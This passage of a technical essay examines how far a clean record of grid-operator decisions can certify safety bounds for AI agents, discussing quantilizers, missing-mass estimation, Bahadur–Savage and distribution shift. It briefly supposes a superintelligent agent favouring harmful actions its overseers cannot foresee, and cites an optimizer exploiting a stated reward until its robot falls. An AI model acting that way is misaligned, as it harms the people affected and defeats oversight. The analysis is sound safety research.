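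The packaged theorem's round constants loosen its bounds. For the grid's 10,000 decisions, it gives 1.6% for dimension 2, compared with 0.66% from the direct calculation, and 0.85% for upper limits, compared with 0.03% from the nesting argument. Its bound is about 6% for dimension 10 and becomes vacuous at dimension 338. A manager with a specific family in mind would do better to analyse that family directly than to look up its dimension.

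Using the dimension can still lower the ceiling a lot. Suppose engineers suspect that a decision is dangerous when a weighted score of 100 yes-or-no features exceeds a threshold, but don't know the weights. By a count that Blumer and colleagues cite, at least 2^4950 different rules have this form, so the union bound can't give a ceiling below about 29%. The dimension is at most 101, and the shuffling argument brings the ceiling down to about 18%, which is still far too high for a power grid.

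The theorem also requires certain events to have well-defined probabilities. Blumer and colleagues describe a family of dimension 1 that violates this condition. For any finite sample, some class in the family contains none of the sampled points but has probability 1. They expect virtually every family that anyone would use in practice to meet the condition.

### Why the dimension has to be finite

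A better proof could improve the constants, but it couldn't remove the dependence on d. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues) shows that for small enough ε and δ, any learning method needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power. The construction used to prove this bound also applies to certificates.

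The family shatters some group of d actions. Suppose one of them is very common and the others equally share a total probability of about d/(4n). A sample of n decisions then contains about d/4 draws from the rare actions, so at least half of the rare actions usually stay unseen. Because the family shatters the group, one of its classes contains exactly the unseen actions, and that class has a probability of at least about d/(8n). A fixed ceiling below d/(8n) would therefore be false too often. With a dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 decisions, this rules out any certificate below about 1.2%.

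If the dimension is infinite, the family shatters groups of every size. Suppose the operators choose uniformly at random among 1,000n actions that the family shatters. The sample misses at least 99.9% of them, and some class in the family contains all the missed actions and none of the sampled ones. That class has probability at least 99.9% but never appears in the sample. Such a distribution exists for every n, so the certificate can fail however large the sample is. A ceiling that depends only on n and δ, and shrinks as n grows whatever P is, therefore exists only if the dimension is finite.

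Even a simple family of catastrophe classes can have infinite VC dimension. For example, the classes could be all the regions of a map bounded by convex polygons. If towns lie on a circle, then however many there are, a polygon with its corners at any chosen subset of them contains those towns and leaves out the rest. Limiting the number of corners makes the dimension finite, and the ceiling then depends on that limit.

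The logarithm in the upper bound can't be removed in general either. Pach and Tardos, in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Size of Epsilon-Nets*, report a 1990 result by Pach and Woeginger that some families of dimension 2 need on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) points to hit every class of size ε. This holds even if someone chooses the points deliberately instead of sampling them at random.

### Paying by the bit

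Managers who can't say what shape a catastrophe would have might still be willing to limit how long its description is. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so at most 2^k classes have a k-bit description, and the union bound becomes

ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

For the grid, each bit in the description of a catastrophe raises the upper bound on its probability by about 0.7 in 10,000. At eight bits per character, a 125-character sentence takes 1,000 bits, so the catastrophe it describes has an upper bound of 7%. At about 1,800 characters, roughly a page, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

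The managers don't have to choose k in advance. If no complete description is the beginning of another, as when each ends with a full stop that can't occur anywhere else, the sum of 2^(−k) over all descriptions is at most 1. If the managers then allot each class δ·2^(−k) of the permitted error, the total is at most δ, and each class gets a ceiling based on the length of its own description. The ceiling for a 20-bit catastrophe is 17 in 10,000, even though the same certificate also covers 1,000-bit ones.

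The managers do have to fix the language in advance. In the earlier example, a saboteur wired explosives to every switch that the operators never touched. If they touched nearly 10,000 switches out of a million, a list of those switches takes about 80,000 bits even in an efficient code, so the bound correctly gives no protection. "Every switch not in the record" is much shorter, but the language can't include that phrase, because its meaning changes with the sample. It can't include "every switch with dust on it" either if the operators' fingers wiped off the dust, because then that meaning also changes with the sample.

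### Simple in whose language?

The description-length bound is valid in any language fixed beforehand. It is useful only if we further assume that real catastrophes have short descriptions in that language, and the sample can't establish that.

The claim has some merit, because many disasters have a short description in terms of their outcomes, such as "more than half of customers lose power". A description of the same class in terms of switch positions may be enormously long, because which commands black out the region depends on every line and relay. The managers can avoid the long description by letting the language refer to a command's real consequences. As before, nobody has to be able to list the commands in the class, and a short description doesn't help if the harm is hidden.

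The bound depends on the length of a class's description, which is easy to confuse with the length of a member's. Taylor's post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* imagines a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom and might produce one full of dangerous nanorobots. Such a burrito may take a vast number of bits to specify, while the class "burritos that contain self-replicating machines" takes a few words. A commenter on the post suggested that fancy burritos are much simpler to describe than nanorobot-filled ones, given the machinery to describe mediocre burritos. The reply was that random thermal detail makes up most of the information in any single burrito, so a preference for simple ones would select small, cold, crystalline ones. It seemed more promising to measure how complicated a change to the whole distribution of ordinary burritos would be. That is a plausible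 answer to "whose language?", since it measures description length relative to ordinary behaviour.

The choice of language can matter when the sample is finite. Any description in one general-purpose programming language works in another if a translation program comes first, so lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. Theorists often play down the choice because this constant stops mattering as n goes to infinity. With 10,000 decisions, however, a translator of 1,800 bytes uses up the whole budget.

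The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that how simple a description seems depends on the language. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. English speakers find this complicated because the definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green". A language could likewise have one short word for "commands that start to cause blackouts in 2032". *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) treats the "no free lunch" theorems as a formal version of Goodman's riddle. These theorems show that every method of learning from examples performs equally well on average if all possible problems are equally likely. A preference for some catastrophe classes over others therefore has to come from outside the data. Engineers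 who know how grids fail have good reasons for their preferences, but those reasons are much weaker against a saboteur who has read the company's dictionary and picks a class with a long description.

### Guarding only against learnable costs

Restricting the family of catastrophes has also come up as a way to build a safer agent. In a 2015 post, Taylor showed that quantilizers follow from requiring the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of the reference behaviour for every possible cost function. Because some of these functions assign a cost to only one action, no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before. Under that cap, the agent does best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

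A commenter under the post objected that no practical algorithm seemed to meet this demand in general, and that it was unclear how to train such an agent. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page also describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. The commenter proposed guarding only against cost functions that are learnable and quick to compute. Engineers could then train two systems in parallel, one to find a cost function on which the agent does much worse than the operators, and the other to adjust the agent to remove the difference.

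The commenter was almost certainly Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. Someone replied by suggesting an adversarial game "as in your post on mimicry", and the game they outlined matches the one in Christiano's essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. In that game, an evaluator called Eva tries to tell whether an action came from an AI system, Arthur, or a human, Hugh. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva is intelligent enough to recognize catastrophic consequences, she can use them to identify Arthur's decisions. This gives Arthur an incentive to avoid such consequences. What Eva can learn to recognize therefore plays the role of the family F.

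For yes-or-no costs, the proposal fits the theory above well. Blumer and colleagues prove that a family is learnable from a sample whose size doesn't depend on P if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A simultaneous certificate exists under the same condition. But the comment was about systems that engineers can train, and some families that are small enough to learn from a modest sample have no known fast learning algorithm. A certificate can cover these families because nobody has to find a catastrophe to bound its probability, but a trained cost function may never represent that catastrophe.

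A system can be easy to train and still belong to a family far too large for the sample. A neural network with a million parameters of eight bits each takes eight million bits to describe. The description-length bound requires about 555 million clean decisions to certify a ceiling of 1% for every catastrophe class that such a network could define. Training may reach only a small part of that family, and a bound for that part could be much tighter, but the managers would have to identify the part before looking at the sample.

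The restriction also gives up some of the original demand's protection. An ordinary quantilizer's cap applies to every action, whether or not anyone could learn what is wrong with it. If a command's harm depends on a pattern that no cost function in the restricted family can represent, the training does not cap that command, and the agent may choose it every time.

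## How much probability lies on outcomes never seen

To use the union bound or the VC dimension, the managers must say beforehand which catastrophe classes they want to cover. They can avoid this by bounding the total probability of all decision types that aren't in the sample. This probability is called the *missing mass*, M, and it is the chance that the operators' next decision will be of an unseen type. A catastrophe class that contains no sampled type consists entirely of unseen types, so its probability can't exceed M. An upper bound on M therefore applies to all such classes at once, including one that a saboteur picks after reading the sample.

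For now, suppose that the log records each decision's type, that each type has its own probability, and that decisions of a given type are either always or never catastrophic. There may be infinitely many types.

### Counting what appeared once

The managers have to estimate M because it depends on P, which they don't know. The *Good–Turing estimate* of M is the share of the sample made up of types that appear exactly once (*singletons*). For a log of ten decisions, with four of type A, three of type B, and one each of C, D and E, the estimate is 3/10.

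To see why this works, remove one decision and check whether its type appears among the other nine. For C, D and E it doesn't, so three of the ten decisions would have surprised someone who had seen only the other nine. Since the removed decision is an independent draw from P, the chance of such a surprise is, on average, the missing mass after nine decisions. In general, with G_n for the estimate, p(x) for the probability of type x, and E for the average over repeated samples,

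E[G_n] = E[M_(n−1)] = Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))^(n−1).

Another observation cannot increase the missing mass, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. For a safety certificate, overestimating the missing mass is better than underestimating it.

In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire (2000) write that Alan Turing developed the Good-Turing method while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that someone picked from a book, and people tended to open the book at the same pages. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had come up before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

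If a saboteur has wired explosives to every untouched switch, the estimate shows how likely the next decision is to set one off. With a million equally likely switches, about 9,900 of the 10,000 decisions involve a switch that appears only once, so the estimate is 99%, which is correct.

### Accurate to a few percentage points

McAllester and Schapire proved that for every distribution P, with probability at least 1 − δ,

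M ≤ G_n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 10,000 decisions at 95% confidence, the ceiling is 9.2 percentage points above the estimate. Later work improved the constants, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) combines the improvements into a bound of 1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/δ)/n) on the error in either direction, which is 5.1 points for the same sample and confidence level. A certificate needs only the upper side, for which the same results give 4.6 points.

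So even if the record contains no singletons, this method gives an upper bound on M of only 4.6%. Because the error shrinks like 1/√n, lowering that bound to one in a million would take more than 21 trillion decisions without a singleton. For one class fixed beforehand, the rule of three gives the same bound after 3 million decisions in which that class never occurs.

Some of this gap comes from the proof and some from the problem itself. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that, for large n, the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n for the Good–Turing estimate and at least 0.25/n for any estimator. No estimator's typical error can therefore shrink faster than 1/√n for all distributions. With 10,000 decisions, the two figures correspond to typical errors of 0.78 and 0.5 percentage points.

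But the distribution that Rajaraman and colleagues use to show how badly Good–Turing can do has about 1.17n equally likely types, which leaves some 43% of the probability unseen. A company with such a record would know it had a problem. Their formula for the squared error is approximately

(1/n) · E[2D/n + (S/n)(1 − S/n)],

where S is the number of types seen once and D the number seen twice. If a log of 10,000 decisions has 100 singletons and 50 types seen twice, the estimate is 1% and the typical error is only about 0.14 points.

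*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives an upper limit on the probability of unseen types that a certificate can use. The limit depends on the number of distinct types in the sample. The paper derives it for a sample whose size is random, which simplifies the mathematics. With 100 types in about 10,000 decisions, the limit is 0.73 percentage points above the estimate at 95% confidence. With very few types, it is still at least 0.22 percentage points above the estimate.

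A better proof might lower that figure, but not below the zero-failure bound of 3 in 10,000, because all the unseen probability could lie on a single rare behavior. The sample therefore cannot show that this probability is below one in a million.

### One unseen type or all of them

The upper bound on the probability of any single unseen type is lower than the bound on their combined probability. Since probabilities add up to one, at most 1,000 types can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. Each of these has at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, so the chance that any of them is absent is below 5%. With 95% confidence, every unseen type therefore has a probability below 1 in 1,000, however many types there are. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives a general formula that gives almost the same figure and shows that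 it can hardly be improved.

Painsky's example is a New Zealand cancer report from 2006. It recorded 58 new cases among Maori females under 30, covering only 37 of the study's 75 cancer types. A doctor who wonders how common one of the other 38 might be can use a bound on each type's probability. Such a bound is enough for the grid company if only one unseen outcome is dangerous. It doesn't help against the saboteur, because each untouched switch has a probability of only one in a million, but together they have a probability of 99%.

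### No estimator has a small relative error everywhere

The errors so far are *absolute*, meaning the difference between the estimate and the truth. If the estimate is one in a billion and the truth is one in a million, the absolute error is tiny, but the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand. Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that M tends to zero as the sample grows, so the absolute error from always guessing zero would tend to zero too. They therefore prefer *relative* error, the size of the mistake as a fraction of M.

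Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, asked whether any estimator M̂ can make the relative error small for all distributions. Their standard is fairly lenient. For every distribution, every tolerance ε and every δ, there must be some sample size beyond which M̂/M is within ε of 1 with probability above 1 − δ. The required size may differ from one distribution to another. They proved that no estimator meets this standard. For every estimator there is a distribution for which

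Pr(|M̂/M − 1| > ε) > ε, with ε = 10^-4,

at every sample size n_k = 6.5 · 2^k, where k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These sizes start at 13, 26 and 52, pass through 6,656 and 13,312, and never end. The distribution is the same at all of them, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem.

The proof starts with a geometric distribution, in which outcome 1 has probability 1/2 and each later outcome is half as likely as the one before. Mossel and Ohannessian keep outcome 1 and split every later outcome into a pair, giving a quarter of its probability to one member and three quarters to the other. For each pair, they can choose which member comes first. They call the resulting distributions *dithered geometric*.

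Let Q and R be two of these distributions that agree on every pair before the kth and make opposite choices for the kth. Let w be the total probability of the kth pair. Each pair has half the total probability of the one before it, so all the later pairs together also have probability w. Q gives the first member of the kth pair probability w/4 and the second 3w/4, and R swaps these two values.

The next step is a *coupling*, a way of drawing a sample from Q and a sample from R together so that they often match, though each on its own is an ordinary random sample from its distribution. If the two draws land before the kth pair, they always match. If they land in the kth pair, both are the first member a quarter of the time, both are the second member a quarter of the time, and they differ half the time. If they land beyond the kth pair, they are independent.

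Now suppose that both samples contain every outcome up to and including the first member of the kth pair, and nothing after it. The samples are then identical, so any estimator gives the same answer for both. But the true missing mass, which is the probability of the second member of the kth pair plus that of everything beyond it, is 3w/4 + w = 7w/4 under Q and w/4 + w = 5w/4 under R. The ratio is 7/5, so any single answer is wrong by at least a sixth of the true value for one of the two.

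With n_k draws, this situation arises with probability at least 2 in 10,000, whatever k is. An estimator must therefore have a failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000 under at least one of Q and R, so at least one of the two choices for the kth pair is bad for it, however the later pairs are arranged. Mossel and Ohannessian make a bad choice for the first pair, then the second, and so on, to build one distribution on which the estimator's failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000 at every n_k.

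This repeats the two-world argument at ever smaller probabilities. However, a relative error of one sixth in one sample out of 10,000 would matter little to a grid company, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no real effort to improve the constants.

Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a simpler proof in which the failures are much larger. They choose P at random using a Dirichlet process, a standard method for generating distributions. The probabilities in P fall off roughly exponentially. For someone who knows this method and has seen n draws, M exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^n, whatever the draws were. After 10,000 decisions, there is a 5% chance that M is above 300 in a million and a 5% chance that it is below about 5 in a million. The ratio between these limits is nearly 60, and it stays about the same however large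 n becomes.

An estimator that does badly on average over these random distributions must do badly on at least one of them. The bound that Ayed and colleagues prove therefore implies that for any estimator there is a distribution on which M differs from the estimate by more than 10% of the estimate in over three quarters of samples, at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

Mossel and Ohannessian extend their theorem to record-breaking values. Suppose the log contains the largest voltage surge after each decision, and we want to estimate the probability that the next surge will exceed the largest one so far. No estimator can learn this probability in relative error for every distribution. Engineers who extrapolate from past extremes therefore need to assume something about the shape of the tail.

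### Frequent surprises are easier to estimate

The Good–Turing estimate does achieve a small relative error if the expected number of singletons grows without limit as the sample grows. This happens for *heavy-tailed* distributions, such as power laws, in which the probability of the jth most common type falls like j^(−1/α) for some α between 0 and 1. It also happens for some lighter tails, but not for geometric ones. Ben-Hamou and colleagues note that for certain geometric distributions, the probability that the estimate is exactly zero does not tend to zero as the sample grows, although M is always positive.

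The only evidence about how often new types of outcome will appear in future is how often the operators have encountered new types so far. If new types keep appearing, the managers can count them to estimate M, the probability that the next outcome is of a type never seen. If new types have almost stopped appearing, the managers have too few to tell whether M is small or extremely small.

Ayed and colleagues show that, for power laws, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimator falls like n^(−α/2), and that no estimator can achieve a faster rate across all power laws. Ignoring constants, the relative error is about 10% after 10,000 decisions if α = 1/2. But the heavy tails that make the missing mass M easy to estimate also keep it large. M falls only like n^(α−1), so in the same example it would be about 1%, and the operators would need to make about a trillion decisions before it reached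 one in a million.

When a distribution has a light tail, M can be estimated if the tail's exact form is known. Mossel and Ohannessian show that for plain geometric distributions, which have one unknown parameter, an estimator can learn the parameter from the sample average and calculate M from it. This approach fails for the dithered family, which has a new unknown choice at every level. To use it, the managers would have to know that their operators' rarest habits follow the same formula as their common ones, but the rarest habits are the ones missing from the record.

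### Sorting actions into types

These methods also need types that can repeat. A full log entry includes the exact time, the load on every line and the weather, so no entry occurs twice. If each full entry counts as a type, all 10,000 decisions are singletons, the estimated probability of unseen types is 100%, and the managers can certify nothing. The same problem arises for an agent whose actions are long texts.

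Grouping similar actions solves this. Kalai and Vempala group texts by the fact they contain, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. This grouping makes sense because rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true. They study *calibrated* language models, which roughly means models that generate facts about as often as those facts occur in natural text. Under some further assumptions, such a model must generate false statements of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

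If the number of types is limited, the managers can bound the average of M before looking at the record. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove that with N types and n decisions, where n is greater than N, the average missing mass is at most N/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. For 10,000 decisions, this bound is 1.8% for 500 types and 0.04% for ten. With unlimited types there is no such bound, because the average can fall arbitrarily slowly as the number of decisions grows.

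The managers can turn this into a certificate at 95% confidence by applying the union bound to all 2^N combinations of types. The ceiling on M is then about 72 in 10,000 for 100 types and 10 in 10,000 for ten. So for ten types, the ceiling that covers every possible choice by a saboteur is only about three times the ceiling for one class fixed beforehand.

The drawback of grouping decisions into types is that it assumes all members of a type are equally safe. Suppose "close breaker 14" appears 300 times in the log, always without trouble, but would kill a repair crew working on the line. The fatal action belongs to a type in the record, so the missing mass doesn't include it. The engineers could split the type according to whether a crew is present, but they would have to know that crews matter, and every such split produces more types and more singletons. If they instead put all decisions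 into one type, the missing mass would be zero, but the certificate would rest entirely on the assumption that all decisions are equally safe.

The managers can relax this assumption by assuming instead that a small share of decisions within the recorded types may be catastrophic. They then have to add that share to the ceiling, just as Vincent and colleagues add an allowance for an inaccurate simulator.

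They also have to fix the grouping before they see the sample. In the log of ten decisions, someone could merge C, D and E into a type called "other", which would then appear three times. The estimate would drop from 30% to zero, although the operators' behaviour hadn't changed.

Repetition within a short period causes a similar error, because the draws are then not independent. If an operator who tries something unusual tends to do it again within the hour, the action appears twice in the log and is left out of the estimate, which may then be much too low.

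### New does not mean harmful

Most new types of decision are harmless. When the company connects its first wind farm, the operators will do many things for the first time, almost all of them routine. A missing mass of 5% means that one decision in 20 will be of a new type, not that one in 20 will be a disaster. For a recognizable catastrophe fixed before the sample, the zero-failure bound of 3 in 10,000 holds even when M is 5%. The managers need the 5% figure only if someone may choose the catastrophe after seeing the record, or if the agent may favour actions that the operators never took.

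Types already seen in the sample can also be harmful. If the operators have topped up transformers with a slow poison hundreds of times, that action adds nothing to the missing mass M, which could be zero while the harm continues.

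## Expected harm when costs have no ceiling

Every bound so far limits the probability of a catastrophe. The quantilizer's guarantee instead limits expected cost, the probability-weighted average harm per decision, to a multiple of the operators' expected cost. A clean sample puts no upper bound on the operators' expected cost.

Suppose the operators never do any harm. If their behaviour changes slightly, so that each decision has probability p of causing harm of size M/p, the expected cost per decision rises by M, however small p is. If M is a million dollars and p is one in a billion, a harmful decision costs a quadrillion dollars, and the chance of seeing one in 10,000 recorded decisions is about 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore almost certain to be clean in both cases, although the expected costs differ by a million dollars per decision. Making the rare disaster a thousand times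 worse would raise that difference to a billion dollars per decision without changing the chance of a clean record.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

No statistical method can get around this problem, as Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Their theorem covers any family of distributions that meets three conditions:

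1. Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family.
3. The family contains every mixture of its members. (To draw from a mixture, toss a biased coin and draw from one distribution or the other.)

Suppose a procedure reports a range of values that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the family. Then, for each of those distributions, the range must also contain any given number at least 95% of the time, so it tells us almost nothing about the mean.

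Romano and Wolf (2000) point out in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that the theorem still holds if every distribution in the family has finite moments of all orders (the averages of the value, its square, its cube and so on). According to *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023), the theorem also covers procedures that use the data to decide when to stop sampling. The managers therefore can't avoid it by collecting decisions until they feel satisfied.

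Harm doesn't quite meet the second condition, because a cost is never negative. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, explain that a known lowest value makes it possible to find lower confidence bounds for a mean. The managers could use such a bound to show that the operators do at least a certain amount of harm on average. But they need to show that the operators do at most a certain amount, which requires knowing the highest possible cost.

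The proof for upper bounds is short. It adapts one that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose a procedure reports an upper bound on expected cost that is true at least 95% of the time for every distribution of costs. Let μ be the operators' actual expected cost, and pick any larger number m. Now build a second distribution, which agrees with the first except that with a small probability ε it replaces the cost with

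(m − (1 − ε)μ)/ε.

The second distribution has an expected cost of exactly m, so the procedure must report at least m in at least 95% of samples from it. A sample of n decisions from the second distribution is also a sample from the first unless it includes the rare cost, which happens with probability at most nε. The procedure must therefore also report at least m in at least 95% − nε of samples from the first distribution. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and m arbitrarily large, the procedure must report infinity in at least 95% of samples from the first distribution.

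If the operators are perfectly harmless, every record is clean, so a procedure without randomization always gives the same answer, which has to be infinity.

Standard methods can make a clean record look like proof of perfect safety. If every observed cost is zero, the average plus or minus two standard errors is zero plus or minus zero. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the old one, gives the same result because every new sample is also all zeros. Romano and Wolf show that both methods can fail almost all the time under some distributions, even when every value lies between 0 and 1. Both become accurate for any fixed distribution as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution, which is unknown.

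### What a ceiling on cost buys

Suppose no decision can do more than some amount C of harm, and non-catastrophic decisions do none. The expected harm is then at most C times the probability of a catastrophe. If the operators have made 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe, their expected harm per decision is at most 0.0003 C at 95% confidence. The bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 100 times larger, or 0.03 C. If ordinary mishaps can do up to some small amount of harm, the operators' bound rises by that amount and the quantilizer's by 100 times that amount.

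When the log records the size of each mishap, a better method is available. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) studies an interval that rests on a 2005 conjecture, which Vlassis and Thomas recently proved. In their simulations, Ming and colleagues found it shorter than every competitor they tried. For yes-or-no data it coincides with the Clopper–Pearson interval, so a clean record still gives a bound of 0.0003 C. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for bounded data, gives about 0.014 C for the same record. This bound is about 45 times larger because the inequality does not use the fact that the recorded costs were all the same.

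The value of C has to come from outside the record. As Chen notes, Bahadur and Savage's argument also shows that no sample can put a reliable upper limit on the largest value a distribution can produce.

There is probably such a value. The quadrillion-dollar disaster above would cost several times what the world economy produces in a year, and it's hard to see how a regional grid could do that much damage. But the ceiling can still be too high to help. If the region has five million inhabitants and the worst outcome is that all of them die, the certificate allows 1,500 expected deaths per decision for the operators and 150,000 for the quantilizer. To bring the operators' figure below one expected death per thousand decisions, the company would need 15 billion clean decisions.

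Harm that spreads beyond the region or lasts for generations raises C further, and someone who counts all future people may see no ceiling. The managers could impose one by counting any harm greater than C as exactly C. The certificate would then be valid for the capped harm, but the loss of a city and the loss of a continent would count as equally bad if both exceeded the cap. Whether that is acceptable is a question about values, which more recorded decisions cannot settle.

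### Limiting the average square instead

A weaker assumption is that the average of the squared cost is at most a known number S². This allows individual disasters of any size, provided the larger ones are rare enough. It rules out a cost of M/p with probability p once p falls below M²/S², because the average squared cost, M²/p, then exceeds S².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected cost is then at most S times the square root of the probability of a catastrophe. The grid's record gives a bound of about 0.017 S for the operators and 1.7 S for the 0.01-quantilizer. If S is ten million dollars, the operators' expected cost is below about $173,000 per decision. This bound shrinks more slowly than the one from a ceiling, so lowering it tenfold takes a hundred times as many clean decisions. *Can we have it all?* (2025) also uses moment restrictions, which it calls necessary, to construct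 confidence intervals that are valid at every sample size even when the data have no upper limit.

The managers need a value for S, not just the knowledge that the average square is finite. The sample can't supply that value, because the variance is among the quantities that Chen lists as beyond any sample's control. The managers would need a reason to believe that losses ten times larger are more than a hundred times rarer. If they are only 30 times rarer, however large the losses get, the average square is infinite even though the expected cost is finite. A company that doesn't know how bad the worst disaster would be probably doesn't know how quickly larger losses become rarer either, though engineers who understand how failures spread might.

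### When the operators also do hidden good

A cost function counts only harm, but operators may also do good that neither the log nor the stated goal records. Carey's *robust reward problem* allows for this. An agent's performance is the sum of a stated reward, which the agent knows, and a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. All the agent knows about the hidden reward is that the demonstrators' expected hidden loss (harm minus benefit) is at most k. The problem is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance across all hidden rewards consistent with this limit.

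No strategy has any guarantee without some value of k. Given k, the best strategy depends on how large the hidden effects can be in each direction.

If hidden effects can only be harmful, a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q, and no other strategy with the same limit on how much it favours any action has a better guarantee. A strategy that gives any probability to an action the operators never take has no guarantee, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting k. Carey points out that some natural compromises between imitation and optimization therefore have no guarantee. For example, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the two may settle on a single action, and if actions vary continuously, the operators take any exact action with probability zero.

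Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If they can be as large as b, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss can reach

k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

Suppose half of the operators' decisions each expose a hospital to one unit of harm, and the other half are phone calls that each do one unit of good by helping the hospital prepare. The net loss is zero, so k = 0. The calls take up staff time, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2 that favors decisions with low running costs drops all of them. It then does one unit of harm per decision, which is the maximum the formula allows when b = 1.

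If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, expected harm stays bounded only if the agent simply imitates the operators. Suppose the operators choose equally often between two actions, one with a hidden harm of X and the other with a hidden benefit of X. An agent that picks the harmful one 51% of the time has an expected hidden loss of 0.02X, which has no limit because X has none. The same argument applies to any departure from the operators' habits.

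Carey also considers the case where hidden harms have a ceiling but hidden benefits don't. The agent can then optimize outright and lose at most the ceiling, or imitate and lose at most k. A quantilizer between these extremes can't guarantee more than the better of the two.

These results assume that the managers know only the net loss k. The zero-failure bound limits gross harm, meaning harm before benefits are subtracted, so the figure of 0.03 C holds even if the operators also do much hidden good. The managers should therefore certify gross harm where they can. A record showing that no decision did serious harm is much stronger evidence for a quantilizer than one showing only that things went well overall.

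Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, and the theory was a poor guide to which strategy did best. Quantilizers beat the optimizer on true performance in all three. In one game, the stated reward was for a hopping robot to lean forward, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. The 0.01-quantilizer had no guarantee in that game, but it did substantially better than imitation. In a pinball game, the only one where the hidden reward could never be positive, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorems concern the worst possible hidden reward, and a particular game may be nothing like the worst case, so these results don't contradict them.

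### Large effects that cancel

In the 2015 post that derived quantilizers from a limit on every possible cost function, Taylor raised the more troubling possibility that most ordinary actions are either very good or very bad because of butterfly effects. For example, a short delay in restoring power makes some people leave home a minute later, which changes whom they meet and might prevent or cause a war decades later. The operators can't foresee these effects, so the good and the bad roughly cancel.

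Suppose every decision has a distant effect of either +X or −X with equal probability. The operators' expected net effect is zero, but their expected cost is X/2, because Taylor's cost function measures how much worse an action is than doing nothing and assigns zero cost to actions that are better. For any q of one half or less, the quantilizer's guarantee then allows an expected cost of X, which is what an agent would incur if it chose only harmful actions. A record with no observed harm would not rule this out, because the effects appear long after observation ends.

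This goes wrong only if the agent's ranking favours the harmful actions. If the ranking has nothing to do with the distant effects, the agent picks good and bad actions in the same proportions as the operators did, and their effects still cancel. An agent that ranks switching plans by fuel cost probably has no such bias. Taylor was concerned about a superintelligent system that could predict which actions would turn out badly, and whose goal might be better served by those actions. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice. An agent that only imitates the operators avoids the problem by keeping their mix of good and bad actions, but it won't run the grid any more cheaply than they do.

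## When the agent's actions are distributed differently from the sample

The agent has to act differently from the operators to run the grid more cheaply than they do, so its decisions won't follow the distribution behind the record. This mismatch is called *distribution shift*. It can happen because the world changes, as when a hard winter follows the mild summers in the record, or because the agent causes it by choosing the actions that rank highest under its goal.

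Let D be the distribution of actions in deployment. An action here includes its situation, so opening a breaker in a snowstorm and opening it on a mild day are different actions. The *density ratio* of an action a, D(a)/P(a), is how many times as likely the action is in deployment as in the reference behaviour. B is the largest value of this ratio.

### A cap on actions is a cap on catastrophes

Take any catastrophe class A. Its probability in deployment is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so

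D(A) = Σ D(a) ≤ Σ B·P(a) = B·P(A),

where both sums run over the actions in A. If no action is more than B times likelier than before, no catastrophe class is either. The proof uses no property of A, so the result holds for every class at once, including those that nobody has named, those that leave no sign, and those that a saboteur picks after reading the record. Multiplying each term by a cost gives the same result for expected harm, which is at most B times its old value.

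The managers still need a number for P(A). For a recognizable catastrophe, the clean record puts P(A) at no more than 3 in 10,000, so a B of 20 would give a ceiling of 0.6% in deployment. For hidden harm, P(A) is unknown, so multiplying it by 20 doesn't give a ceiling.

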